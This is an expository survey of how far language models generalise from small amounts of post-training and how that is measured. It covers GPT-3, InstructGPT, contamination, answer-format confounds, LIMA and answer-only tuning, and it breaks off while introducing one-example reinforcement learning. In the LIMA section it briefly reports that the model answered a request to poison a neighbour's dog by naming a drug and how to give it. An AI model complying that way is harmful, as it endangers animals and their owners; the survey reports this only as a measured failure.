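# How far language models generalise from a small amount of instruction, and how this is measured

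## The question and where it comes from

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Its developers then train it further on a much smaller set of examples so that it behaves in a chosen way, such as answering questions or solving mathematics problems. These examples cover only a small fraction of what people will later ask. Generalisation is the effect of this further training on the model's behaviour outside the examples. Researchers disagree about how far it extends, why, and how to tell.

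Suppose a developer takes a model that has only learnt to continue text and trains it on 300 English questions, each with a good English answer. A user then asks it, in French, for a poem about the sea, although the examples contain no French and no poems. What would have to be true for the model to succeed?

The model would need to know French, and have some idea of verse, before it saw the 300 examples, since they teach neither. This is the easier condition to meet. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 was 93% English by word count, and the other 7% still amounted to billions of words.

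The training would also have to change more than how the model answers English questions. The same 300 answers fit the rules "answer English questions", "do what the request asks" and "write as an agreeable person would", and the developer never said which one was intended. *Generalization Analogies* (2023), a study of how fine-tuned models generalise to unfamiliar cases, found that models mix up the last two when the examples leave the choice open. A request in French also has to trigger whichever rule the model has learned, so a model with separate habits for separate languages could know French well and still fail.

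*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further with the help of about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked the model's own attempts. More than 96% of the training data was in English. When the team asked both models, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 replied with more story requests, such as one about a child and the games of the gods.

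Ouyang and colleagues chose this one prompt because it showed the effect, though they did not pick among the outputs. They did not count how often InstructGPT managed it, and they noticed that it often answered in English when the request was in another language. The test was also less clean than the imaginary one, because the task was already familiar from training even though the language was nearly new. Open-ended writing made up nearly half of the prompts that customers sent in, and the paper's example of a training request is for a story about a wise frog. Better measurements came later. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) found that a few thousand examples in any one of 12 languages taught a model to follow some instructions in the others.

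### Turing's child machine and McCarthy's advice taker

People hoped to get a lot out of a little teaching long before there were machines that could test the idea. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, came to it through an objection he credited to Ada Lovelace, that a machine can only do what we tell it to do. He compared an idea put into such a machine to a hammer striking a piano string, which sounds and then falls quiet. He also used the comparison of an atomic pile, where a neutron entering from outside causes a disturbance that dies away unless the pile is above a critical size, in which case the disturbance keeps growing. He thought most human minds were subcritical, giving back less than one idea for each idea they receive. A few respond with a whole theory, full of secondary and more remote ideas, and he asked whether a machine could be made to do the same.

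Turing's practical proposal was to program the mind of a child and then educate it, rather than program an adult mind directly. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he reckoned that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish an adult mind if they threw nothing away. Starting with a child's mind seemed quicker. He imagined it as something like a new notebook, with little mechanism and a great many blank sheets.

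Turing also saw a limit to teaching by reward and punishment alone. The pupil can take in roughly no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so a child learning a poem this way would be punished many times. The teacher therefore needs to be able to tell the machine things. In Turing's example, the machine stores two statements: the teacher says "Do your homework now", and everything the teacher says is true. It combines them and starts on the homework.

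John McCarthy (1959), in *Programs with Common Sense*, based a whole design on that sort of step. His advice taker, a joint project with Marvin Minsky, was to store its knowledge as sentences in a formal language and draw conclusions from them. A person could then improve its behaviour "merely by making statements to it", while knowing next to nothing about how the program worked. McCarthy defined a program as having common sense if it works out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what people tell it, combined with what it already knows. A new sentence lets a program draw more conclusions if the program already holds many others. McCarthy listed this use of previous knowledge first among the advantages of describing a situation to a machine, as one does with a person, over giving it a sequence of commands.

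McCarthy doubted that nerve nets, the forerunners of today's neural networks, would work. He argued that very few of the behaviours a net can represent are interesting and, worse, that a small change in behaviour that is easy to describe in words has no simple counterpart in the net. He compared this to breeding animals from blueprints, where a mutation would usually produce a wart instead of a useful change.

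### What changed with GPT-3

Sixty-one years later, a neural network called GPT-3 did take instruction in ordinary sentences. Until then, researchers usually got a language model to do a task well by training it on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of that task. This training adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Brown and colleagues put a description of the task into the prompt, usually with between 10 and 100 worked examples, and let the model continue the text without changing any of its weights.

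One of their tests asked GPT-3 to recover a word with a random symbol inserted between each pair of letters, so that "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" should give "succession". It succeeded about 8% of the time with only an instruction, 45% with one worked example, and about 67% with a hundred. Brown and colleagues took this improvement as a sign that the model was learning the task on the spot, because text from the web is unlikely to contain such puzzles, though they could not be certain of that. In another test, closer to McCarthy's idea, they told GPT-3 that a "Gigamuru" is a kind of Japanese musical instrument, and it produced a sentence about having got one from an uncle and loving to play it at home.

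GPT-3 did worse on other tasks. It could hardly ever reverse the letters of a word, even after a hundred examples. It got about 80% of three-digit additions right, but only about a quarter of four-digit ones. A search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the sums. But a person who has learnt to add does not get so much worse when the numbers have a fourth digit.

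Brown and colleagues said they did not know whether the examples in a prompt taught the model a new task from scratch or only helped it recognise a task it had met in training. They thought the answer probably varied by task, with translation plainly coming from the training text and the word puzzles perhaps learnt from scratch. The same doubt applies to nearly every later result about teaching a model with a few examples, whether the examples are in the prompt or are used to change the weights.

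### How developers train a model

Researchers use a few standard terms for the ways of teaching a model, and the disputes are hard to follow without them.

| Term | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model goes through a vast body of text and learns to predict each next piece of it | After "The capital of Peru is", it learns to expect "Lima" |
| Base model | This is the model as pretraining leaves it | It may follow "What is the capital of Peru?" with "What is the capital of Chile?", as a list of quiz questions would |
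| Post-training | Developers train the base model further to shape how it behaves | A base model becomes a chat assistant |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | The model learns to reproduce example answers | The developer supplies "What is the capital of Peru?" together with "Lima" |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | The model writes its own answers and an automatic check rewards the correct ones | The model tries 17 × 24 eight times, and each attempt that ends in 408 earns a reward |
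| In-context learning | The model picks up a task from the prompt, and its weights stay as they were | The prompt reads "sea: mer, dog: chien, bread:" and the model writes "pain" |

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on pairs of an instruction and a good response. InstructGPT started with this, then used reinforcement learning, with rewards from a second model trained to predict the contractors' rankings. RLVR replaces that second model with a check that a program can run, such as whether the final number is correct.

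In discussions of post-training, "small" means small relative to pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing for the supervised stage and 60 for reinforcement learning, while pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. The two later stages together took less than 2% as much computing as pretraining. These figures are for one model in 2022, but they show why people found the change in behaviour so surprising.

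Turing's remark about rewards also helps show how little information RLVR gives a model. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine open models of up to 8 billion weights on puzzles. Each run had 500 steps, with 64 puzzles per step and eight attempts at each puzzle, for a total of 256,000 attempts. If each attempt were marked only right or wrong, the marks could carry at most 256,000 bits, or 32 kilobytes, about as much as the plain text of a long essay. Small extra rewards for the layout of the answer and the language of the reasoning raise this limit somewhat. Anything else that improves the model has to come from the puzzles or from what the model already contained.

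### Three things called generalisation

People use "generalise" to mean at least three things. The most modest is handling new questions of the same kind. For example, a model trained on some additions gets other additions right. A more demanding one is handling a new kind of task, as when a model trained on question answering writes a usable summary. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) tests this directly with a collection of more than 1,600 language tasks, some of which are kept out of training. The third is acting on the consequences of what the model was taught, which is what McCarthy wanted from the advice taker.

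In experiments by Dobler and colleagues, training helped models much more with new questions than with new tasks. They trained the models on 62 kinds of puzzle, from areas such as arithmetic, logic and geometry, and held back 30 other kinds. After training in English alone, the average score rose by 25.9 percentage points on new English puzzles of the 62 familiar kinds and by 9.1 points on the 30 unfamiliar kinds. For French versions of the same puzzles, the gains were 21.8 and 8.8 points. The gains were only a little smaller in French, but unfamiliar kinds of puzzle reduced them by well over half.

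The ratio between the gains is only a rough guide, because the two sets of puzzles may differ in difficulty. The unfamiliar puzzles also come from the same broad areas as the familiar ones, which probably makes generalisation look stronger than it is. In addition, the training rewarded reasoning in English. Afterwards the models mostly reasoned in English whatever language a puzzle was in, so they largely solved a French puzzle as if it were an English one. This works for puzzles, but it would help less when the language itself matters, as in a French poem.

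There is also no sharp line between a new question and a new task. In *English is Not All You Need* (2026), Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues fine-tuned models to call software tools, using 1,535 tools for training and 49 others for testing. One could call each test item a new task, because the tool is new, or another question of the same kind, because the model still has to pick a tool and fill in its details. Novelty depends, too, on which stage of training one means. A model fine-tuned only on poetry has not seen recipes in fine-tuning, but it has seen them in pretraining (*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, 2024). The variety of the training examples also matters, at least in the symbolic experiments of *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024), where models followed unseen instructions only after training on a large and varied set of instructions.

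Drawing consequences is another kind of generalisation, and a model can fail at it even when the subject stays the same. Suppose a developer trains a model on the statement that a certain museum closes on Mondays. A model that repeats the statement when asked about opening hours has learnt a fact. If a tourist whose only free day is Monday asks for a plan and the model sends her somewhere else, it has also drawn a conclusion that no training example stated. A model may also draw conclusions the developer never had in mind. The 300 answers in the opening case are evidence about the capitals and recipes they mention, but also about what sort of person writes such answers.

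Three views of how far a small amount of instruction generalises, and why, recur in the research. The first is that post-training mainly brings out abilities and ways of responding that the model acquired in pretraining. The second is that a model infers a general trait, such as a character or an aim, from narrow examples and then shows it in situations quite unlike them. The third is that a model reuses and recombines patterns from its training, and fails when a problem requires something those patterns do not supply.

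## How generalisation beyond the training examples is measured

Experiments support each of these views, partly because researchers test generalisation in different ways. One team keeps some tasks out of training, another misspells the test questions, and a third makes up facts. A model may do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was designed.

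In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) proposed a scheme for comparing tests of generalisation and applied it to 619 experiments from 449 papers. They classify each experiment by its purpose, the type of generalisation it tests (to new tasks, languages or subject areas, for example), how the test data differ from the training data, where that difference comes from, and which stage of training it concerns.

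They describe the difference between training and test data with two probabilities. p(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, and p(y|x) is how likely each output is, given the input. When a model trained to sort restaurant reviews into positive and negative has to sort film reviews, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays roughly the same. This is a covariate shift, by far the most common kind in the experiments they reviewed. In a label shift, the same input calls for a different output. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. In a full shift, both probabilities change.

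Many researchers assume that their test data differ from the training data but do not verify it. Hupkes and colleagues found that such assumptions had become more common over five years, mostly in tests that use a pretrained model without further training. They suspected the cause was the growing use of huge training datasets, which are often unpublished.

How much control the experimenter has depends on where the difference between the training and test examples comes from. The common test designs can be ordered from least control to most, with tests in which the model learns during the test itself as a special case at the end.

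| Test design | Where the test material comes from | Training that the test should be new to |
|---|---|---|
| Keep some tasks out of training | Existing datasets | Fine-tuning |
| Train in one domain and test in others | Existing datasets | Post-training |
| Change the wording or numbers of known problems | Existing questions, edited | Any training on the original questions |
| Invent facts or a whole world | Material made for the experiment | All earlier training |
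| Teach the model something during the test | Either | All earlier training, if the lesson is really new |

### Held-out tasks and other domains

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) collects 46 tasks that involve arguments, such as spotting personal attacks and writing counterarguments. The researchers chose five as test tasks, one for each of five skills. For each test task, they fine-tuned eight open models on the other 45 tasks and, for comparison, separately fine-tuned the same models on the test task itself.

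The best model overall, Mistral-22b, scored 0.890 out of 1 at spotting personal attacks when trained on the other tasks, and 0.912 when trained on that task directly. It did much worse at judging how similar two arguments are, scoring 0.468 when trained on the other tasks and 0.636 when trained on that one. Ajjour and colleagues concluded that the models had only a limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks of this sort.

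The 0.890 is only slightly higher than the 0.867 that GPT-4.1 scored without fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence of good generalisation. The comparison doesn't include scores for the open models before fine-tuning, so it cannot show how much the 45 other tasks helped them. The test tasks were also not all new. One was to divide web texts into parts that argue for something and parts that do not, and the training set still included three other datasets for the same task. FLAN, an early instruction-tuned model from Google, avoided this problem because its developers held out whole families of similar tasks. Still, all eight models did worse on dividing up web texts than they did after training on that dataset directly, and this is stronger evidence of a failure to generalise because they had trained on three similar datasets.

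Training a model in one domain and testing it in others avoids the need to decide which tasks are related. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared models on four mathematics benchmarks, four benchmarks of other reasoning, such as science questions and planning, and four that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. This design can show whether training only on mathematics improves other abilities. But the model probably read plenty of science and conversation in pretraining, so a gain in those domains may come from using old knowledge better.

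### Altered problems and invented worlds

A researcher can also change a problem's surface details while keeping the method of solving it the same. GSM-Symbolic, for example, changes the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. If a model's score then falls, the model was relying on something other than the method. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) surveyed more than 250 studies of English language models and found that even the models' basic abilities were sensitive to the particular input and its surface features.

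Very small changes to a question can lower a model's score. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) added typos to the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. With typos in 5% of the words, or three words in a sixty-word question, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. The score of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a model trained to reason before it answers, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although most of its reasoning suggested that it had noticed the typos.

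A fall like this shows that a model is fragile, but it is weaker evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar input. The web is full of typos, so a misspelt question is hardly a new kind of input. Some changes also make a problem harder for anyone, since a typo can hide an important word and larger numbers make sums longer. A steady score is limited evidence too, because the altered problem still has the structure of the original.

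Experimenters have much more control when they invent the material. Psychologists have long tested whether children know how to form plurals by asking about made-up words such as "wug". Hupkes and colleagues pointed out that the same test is hard to interpret for a large language model, because nobody outside the company that built it can check that the word was absent from its training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing new people, places and events, or a whole artificial language.

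Only 11% of the experiments that Hupkes and colleagues reviewed used entirely generated data, and they knew of very few studies that had checked whether results on such data carry over to natural text. An invented fact may also be less new than it seems. In GPT-3's sentence about the "Gigamuru", only the name was new, because the model's training data included text about many Japanese musical instruments.

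### Learning during the test

*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) introduces LearnArena, a benchmark designed to measure how well a model learns, whereas most tests measure what a model can already do. It covers learning from an instructor, from a written description of a concept, and from the model's own experience.

Hu and colleagues concluded that the ability to use concepts emerges as models get larger. In one of their experiments, four Qwen models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights played six two-player games, including checkers, poker and Stratego, against Qwen2.5-32B. They played either with no guidance or with a written description of the rules and good strategies. The smallest model did worse with the description in every game, while the two largest usually did better.

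The comparison measures the same model with and without the lesson, so its starting ability cancels out. But each win rate came from 20 matches, which gives a standard error of about 11 percentage points for two evenly matched players, so a small difference on any one game could be due to chance. Books and websites also explain checkers and poker at length, so the description may have reminded the larger models of something they already knew.

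Their own results on six logic and planning tasks make the conclusion about size less certain. A 7-billion-weight model improved on all six when given hints about the concepts involved, rising from 36% to 42% on one set of logic puzzles. A 72-billion-weight model rose only from 54% to 57% on those puzzles and did not improve on two of the six tasks.

Some of the study's other experiments test fine-tuning, because they change the learner's weights. In one, a learner trained on a teacher's solutions and its answers to follow-up questions did better than one trained on the solutions alone. The questions may well have helped, but they also gave the learner more text to train on.

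### What counts as out-of-distribution

Researchers call test data out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. This definition is easy to apply to a program trained to recognise ten animals in photographs, because a picture of an eleventh animal is OOD. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, starts from the observation that such models have no closed list of categories, so the boundary between OOD and other data is no longer well defined.

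Language models are trained in several stages on different data, so an input can be out-of-distribution (OOD) for one stage but not another. *AP-OOD* (2026), which presents a method for detecting unusual inputs, lists this ambiguity and the secrecy of training data among the obstacles to using such methods on large language models. Calling data OOD, like calling a task new, makes sense only if one says which stage of training is meant. A researcher can check whether a test differs from a fine-tuning set, but can rarely do the same for pretraining data.

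*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a language-model benchmark's distribution to include its prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges. By this definition, asking for the same answers in a new layout is a distribution shift. A model can also look robust simply because a benchmark resembles its pretraining text.

Some researchers give up realism to know exactly what the model has seen. Suresh and colleagues trained a model with 25 million weights from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain almost no typos, so misspelt words were out-of-distribution for this model, unlike for Llama. The model read single characters, so a typo could not also change how the text was split into tokens.

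They then added typos to new stories and examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into features. The number of active features rose almost in proportion to the number of typos. With a typo in every word, the sixth of the model's eight layers had nearly 30% more active features than with clean text. This is good evidence that a model's internal activity changes in response to unfamiliar input, and the cause is unusually clear. But the number of active features does not measure how well the model handles the typos, and a model trained only on simple stories may respond to them quite differently from one trained on the web.

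### Finding the test in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Developers usually detect it by searching for strings that appear in both the test and the training data. OpenAI looked for matching runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. When the training data are secret, outsiders can only test whether a model seems to have memorised a text. Both methods tend to miss reworded questions.

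Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much this matters in the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They searched all of its post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. They first converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then used a language model to classify whether the closest matches posed the same problem as a test question, and checked its classifications against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand.

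They found at least one such semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test set from the programming contest site Codeforces. Together, the standard filters removed 10.9% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. They also found that Olmo's reinforcement learning data contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since removed the copies.

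The figure for MBPP depends on a broad definition of a duplicate. A training text counts if learning to solve its problem is enough to solve the test problem too, even if the training problem is more general. For example, one MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, and almost any large collection of code will include a function that does this. Training on such a function could be considered either contamination or part of learning to program.

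Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories, into halves and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the unseen one. Training on texts that were merely similar to the test questions barely changed accuracy. When duplicates made up only 4 in every 10,000 training items, the rate they estimated for real training data, accuracy on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points.

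They call this shallow generalisation, because the gain extends to new questions from the same benchmark but mostly not to related benchmarks. Removing the exact test questions from training therefore does not make a benchmark a fair test. It is harder to say how shallow the gain was, because Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective stories they used as the related benchmark for MuSR, against about 24% for guessing, and a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up there.

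### The transfer ratio and the answer format

One way to compare gains across domains on a common scale is a transfer ratio, which is the relative gain outside the trained domain divided by the relative gain inside it. If training on mathematics raises a model's mathematics score from 40 to 60 and its history score from 30 to 33, the relative gains are 20/40 = 0.50 and 3/30 = 0.10, and the transfer ratio is 0.10/0.50 = 0.2. A ratio of 1 would mean that both scores improved in the same proportion, and a negative ratio would mean that the history score fell.

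The Transferability Index of Huan and colleagues is the same calculation, except that they average the relative gains over several benchmarks and multiply the result by 100, so the example would score 20.

Now suppose the base model has learned enough history to score 30 but scores 10, because it often writes its answers in a form that the marking program does not recognise. The trained model still scores 33. Its relative gain is now 23/10 = 2.3, and the ratio is 2.3/0.5 = 4.6. Transfer seems 23 times as large as before, although the trained model is no better. Measuring gains in points instead of percentages reduces the error but does not remove it, since the ratio still rises from 3/20 = 0.15 to 23/20 = 1.15.

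Low starting scores also cause problems in practice. Huan and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics solutions from a larger model, and one version got an index of 741.5 for other kinds of reasoning. Nearly all of this came from the planning benchmark ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7 to 69.3. Scores rose on one of the other three benchmarks and fell on two, and without ACPBench the index would be about −25. This version's small gain in mathematics also inflated the index, which divides by that gain. Two other versions, trained in different ways, also scored between 65 and 70 on ACPBench. A problem with the base model's answer format would explain that pattern, although the scores alone are not enough to prove it.

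In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured the effect of answer format directly. Most benchmarks rely on an answer extractor, a program that finds the final answer in the model's text. Many extractors look first, or only, for a box, which is typesetting code that mathematicians put around a result. A base model ended its response to a question about a runner's average speed with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s". After RLVR on mathematics, the same model gave the same answer in a box. An extractor that reads only boxes marked the base model's answer wrong.

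Lyu tested four pairs of models with about 7 billion weights, each pair consisting of a base model and an RLVR-trained version of it. Lyu scored the same outputs with extractors from public code and with a new extractor that accepts a clear answer in either form. On three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the new one, so 82% of the apparent gain came from the answer format. The share was still 77% when the answers were read instead by language models that did not know which model had written each response.

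This does not mean that 82% of published gains are false, because Lyu chose which extractors to use on which benchmarks and did not reproduce the developers' published scores. For a pair of 32-billion-weight models with a different training recipe, almost none of the gain came from the format. The confound also arises without boxes. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a scoring program treated the last option mentioned in a response as its answer, so it marked down models that gave the right answer and then explained why the others were wrong. On one test, this produced a false advantage of 29.8 points for the fine-tuned model.

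### New gains and old abilities

An average score can hide large changes in both directions. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compare a model's answers to each question before and after training. They count answers that change from wrong to right separately from those that change from right to wrong, and subtract the changes they would expect from guessing.

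Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 four-option questions right both before and after training, but 15 answers have changed from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong. Lucky guesses should cause a fraction (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1) of all questions to change in each direction, where a and b are the shares the model gets right before and after training, and k is the number of options. Here that is 0.4 × 0.4/3, or about 5 questions. Beyond guessing, the model has therefore gained about 10 correct answers and lost about 10, although its average score is unchanged.

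The correction assumes that the guesses before and after training are independent. A model that tends to repeat its old guesses would change fewer answers by chance, so the correction would remove too much. Harmon and colleagues also warn that a new correct answer may reflect better access to knowledge the model already had, and that the knowledge behind a lost answer may still be in the model.

Comparisons between training methods need the same care. On a test of following instructions, Huan and colleagues found that one trained model scored 27.7 points higher than another. The higher-scoring model had gained only 0.8 points over the base model, while the other had lost 26.9. A report that one method "transfers better" would not show that nearly all of the difference came from the other model losing an ability the base model already had.

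### The controls a sound study needs

A fair comparison should not penalise the base model for being unfamiliar with the answer format. Harmon and colleagues gave base models a few worked examples solely to show them the format, but this is not standard practice. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) recounts that Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers that claimed gains in reasoning from reinforcement learning, and found that the papers gave base-model scores well below those reported elsewhere. Another check is to train a copy of the model with rewards for the answer format alone. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) compared such a run with its main method, which rewards a model for being confident. The main method generally did better, so format did not fully explain its results.

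A study should also test several checkpoints, the versions of a model saved at different points in training. In a review of earlier work, Harmon and colleagues cite evidence that during fine-tuning, models often stop producing solutions that they had produced at an earlier stage. Testing only the final checkpoint would miss these solutions, but picking the checkpoint with the best test score would overstate how well the method works.

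Results from one family of models may not hold for another. Lyu examined seven pairs of smaller models, and only four showed a clear gain outside mathematics that the new extractor could measure. Three of those four started from a Qwen model. Results from Qwen alone might therefore reflect how its developers pretrained it.

Finally, both training and testing involve chance, so researchers should repeat the training and collect several answers to each question. Ajjour and colleagues used one random seed for all their experiments. Two DeepSeek models rated the quality of arguments better after training on other tasks than after training on that one, which the researchers took as a sign of transfer. The smaller model scored 0.519 after training on other tasks and 0.512 after training on the task itself, and without repeated runs there is no way to tell whether that difference is due to chance.

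## The view that a little training brings out what pretraining taught

If post-training mainly brings out abilities that a model already has, a small amount of it should be enough. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, their word for the later training that makes a model useful to people, then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

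A subdistribution is part of the range of text a model can produce. The web contains quarrels, exam papers, advertisements and patient answers to questions, and a base model can continue any of these. According to the hypothesis, post-training gets the model to write like the people who answer questions, using knowledge it already has.

Since then, researchers have cut the training down to a thousand examples, to answers without their questions, to a single mathematics problem, and to rewards given at random. In some models, much of the improvement remained. This is the best argument for the view, because whatever the training did not contain must have come from somewhere else, but it is hard to tell exactly what improved.

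### A thousand examples

Instruction tuning began with large collections of tasks, such as the one used for FLAN, and by 2023 some collections contained millions of examples. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, took 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The requests varied widely, but nearly all the answers had the tone of a helpful assistant.

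Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMa model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples instead. In experiments with a smaller LLaMa model, more varied questions and better answers both helped, but using 16 times as many examples did not.

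The clearest support for the hypothesis came from conversations. LIMA's 1,000 training examples each had only one exchange, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. Zhou and colleagues then trained a new version with 30 dialogues added, and it failed on 1 of 46. Ten conversations are a small test, but 30 dialogues can hardly teach a model from scratch to follow what "it" refers to three messages later, so the model must have had most of this ability already.

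The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker evidence. The 43% includes ties, and people choosing between two answers respond to tone and layout, which are what the examples taught. A preference for LIMA's answer doesn't show that LIMA could solve a hard problem as well as GPT-4.

Safe responses to harmful requests were also harder to bring out. The training set included 13 examples of full or partial refusals, and LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user asked what to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA named a drug and explained how to give it. Its pretraining data surely included plenty of text saying that poisoning pets is wrong, so the relevant knowledge was not enough to make it refuse.

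Using held-out tasks as evidence has a similar problem. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, removed everything from the task descriptions in the training data except the form of the output, such as a list of permitted labels. Models tuned on these reduced descriptions did about as well as models tuned on the full ones. With little training data, the instruction-tuned model scored 43% on unseen classification tasks and the untuned model scored 30%, but guessing at random among the permitted answers scored 42.6%.

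This supports the claim that tuning teaches format. But it also means that a higher score on held-out tasks may not reflect any ability to do those tasks, whether from pretraining or from tuning.

### Answers without questions

LIMA's examples still showed the model which answer belonged to which question. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, John Hewitt and three colleagues at Stanford removed the questions and fine-tuned two base models on the 1,030 LIMA answers alone, each following an empty prompt. They then used a language model to compare the responses of these models with those of the same base models tuned on complete pairs of questions and answers. If training on answers alone were just as good, the answer-only models would win half the comparisons.

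The same team also trained models on pairs from a single narrow task. The table gives these models' win rates against the models tuned on LIMA's complete pairs.

| Training material | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA answers without questions | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
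| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Why would training on answers alone work? The team measured how often a model gives the right answer to an instruction a higher probability than a good answer to some other instruction:

p(right answer | instruction) > p(other answer | instruction)

This held 80.4% of the time for the base version of Llama-2-7B and 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version. The base model can therefore match answers to questions about as well as the tuned one. It still fails to answer because it gives a higher probability to other text, such as another question.

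Suppose the base model gives a weight of 60 to writing another question, 2 to the right answer and 0.5 to an answer to a different question. If training on answers multiplies the weight of every answer by 50, the weights become 60, 100 and 25. The right answer is now the most likely, although the training did not favour it over the other answer.

Fewer than 10% of the LIMA answers begin by repeating the question, which would put the question back into the training data, and removing this repetition hardly changed the result for OLMo. Instruction tuning during pretraining could also explain the result. Nobody outside Meta can rule this out for Llama-2, but OLMo's developers did not deliberately include any instruction data, and OLMo behaved much like Llama-2.

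Training on a narrow task can also bring out general instruction following, which is more surprising because most of the answers in these tasks look nothing like a good answer to an ordinary request. A model trained on school mathematics still answered a request for tiramisu with a fairly normal recipe, although it often ended its answers with four hash marks and a number, as the mathematics solutions did. The models trained on narrow tasks are clearly worse than the ones trained on LIMA, though, and the chess training failed altogether. That model wrote almost nothing but chess games, perhaps because the openings are so predictable.

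Hewitt and his colleagues also asked how small a change would do, and wrote one by hand. At each step, they multiplied the base model's probability for each possible next word w, given the text x so far, by a probability from three rules:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first rule steadily raises the probability that the answer ends. The second changes the probabilities of 15 words and symbols by fixed amounts, mostly to make the model less likely to repeat the prompt's formatting or hedge with words like "I" and "should". The third gives every word already used a score of −1.5, which multiplies its weight by e^−1.5, or about 0.22.

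Llama-2-7B with these rules won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as it did after training on the best of the narrow tasks. Without the rule about ending the answer, it won 10.4%. None of the rules depends on what the user asked, so the facts in the answers, and the answers' relevance to the request, must come from the base model. The answers were often mediocre, and the team chose the rules by trying them on a separate set of requests. Still, the result is hard to explain if a base model lacks the ability to follow instructions.

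In a plain-language account of *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt also gives a pessimistic reading. The model trained on poems did not answer everything in verse, so it may be difficult to change a model's overall behaviour by training it on a narrow set of examples. A model fine-tuned for one job may act as a general chatbot whenever users ask for something else.

### One mathematics problem

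Mathematics takes more reasoning than writing a passable recipe, so it may need more training. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025). They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model built for mathematics. They first trained it on 1,209 problems and ranked these by how much its success rate on each one varied during training. Then they trained the original base model on a single problem.

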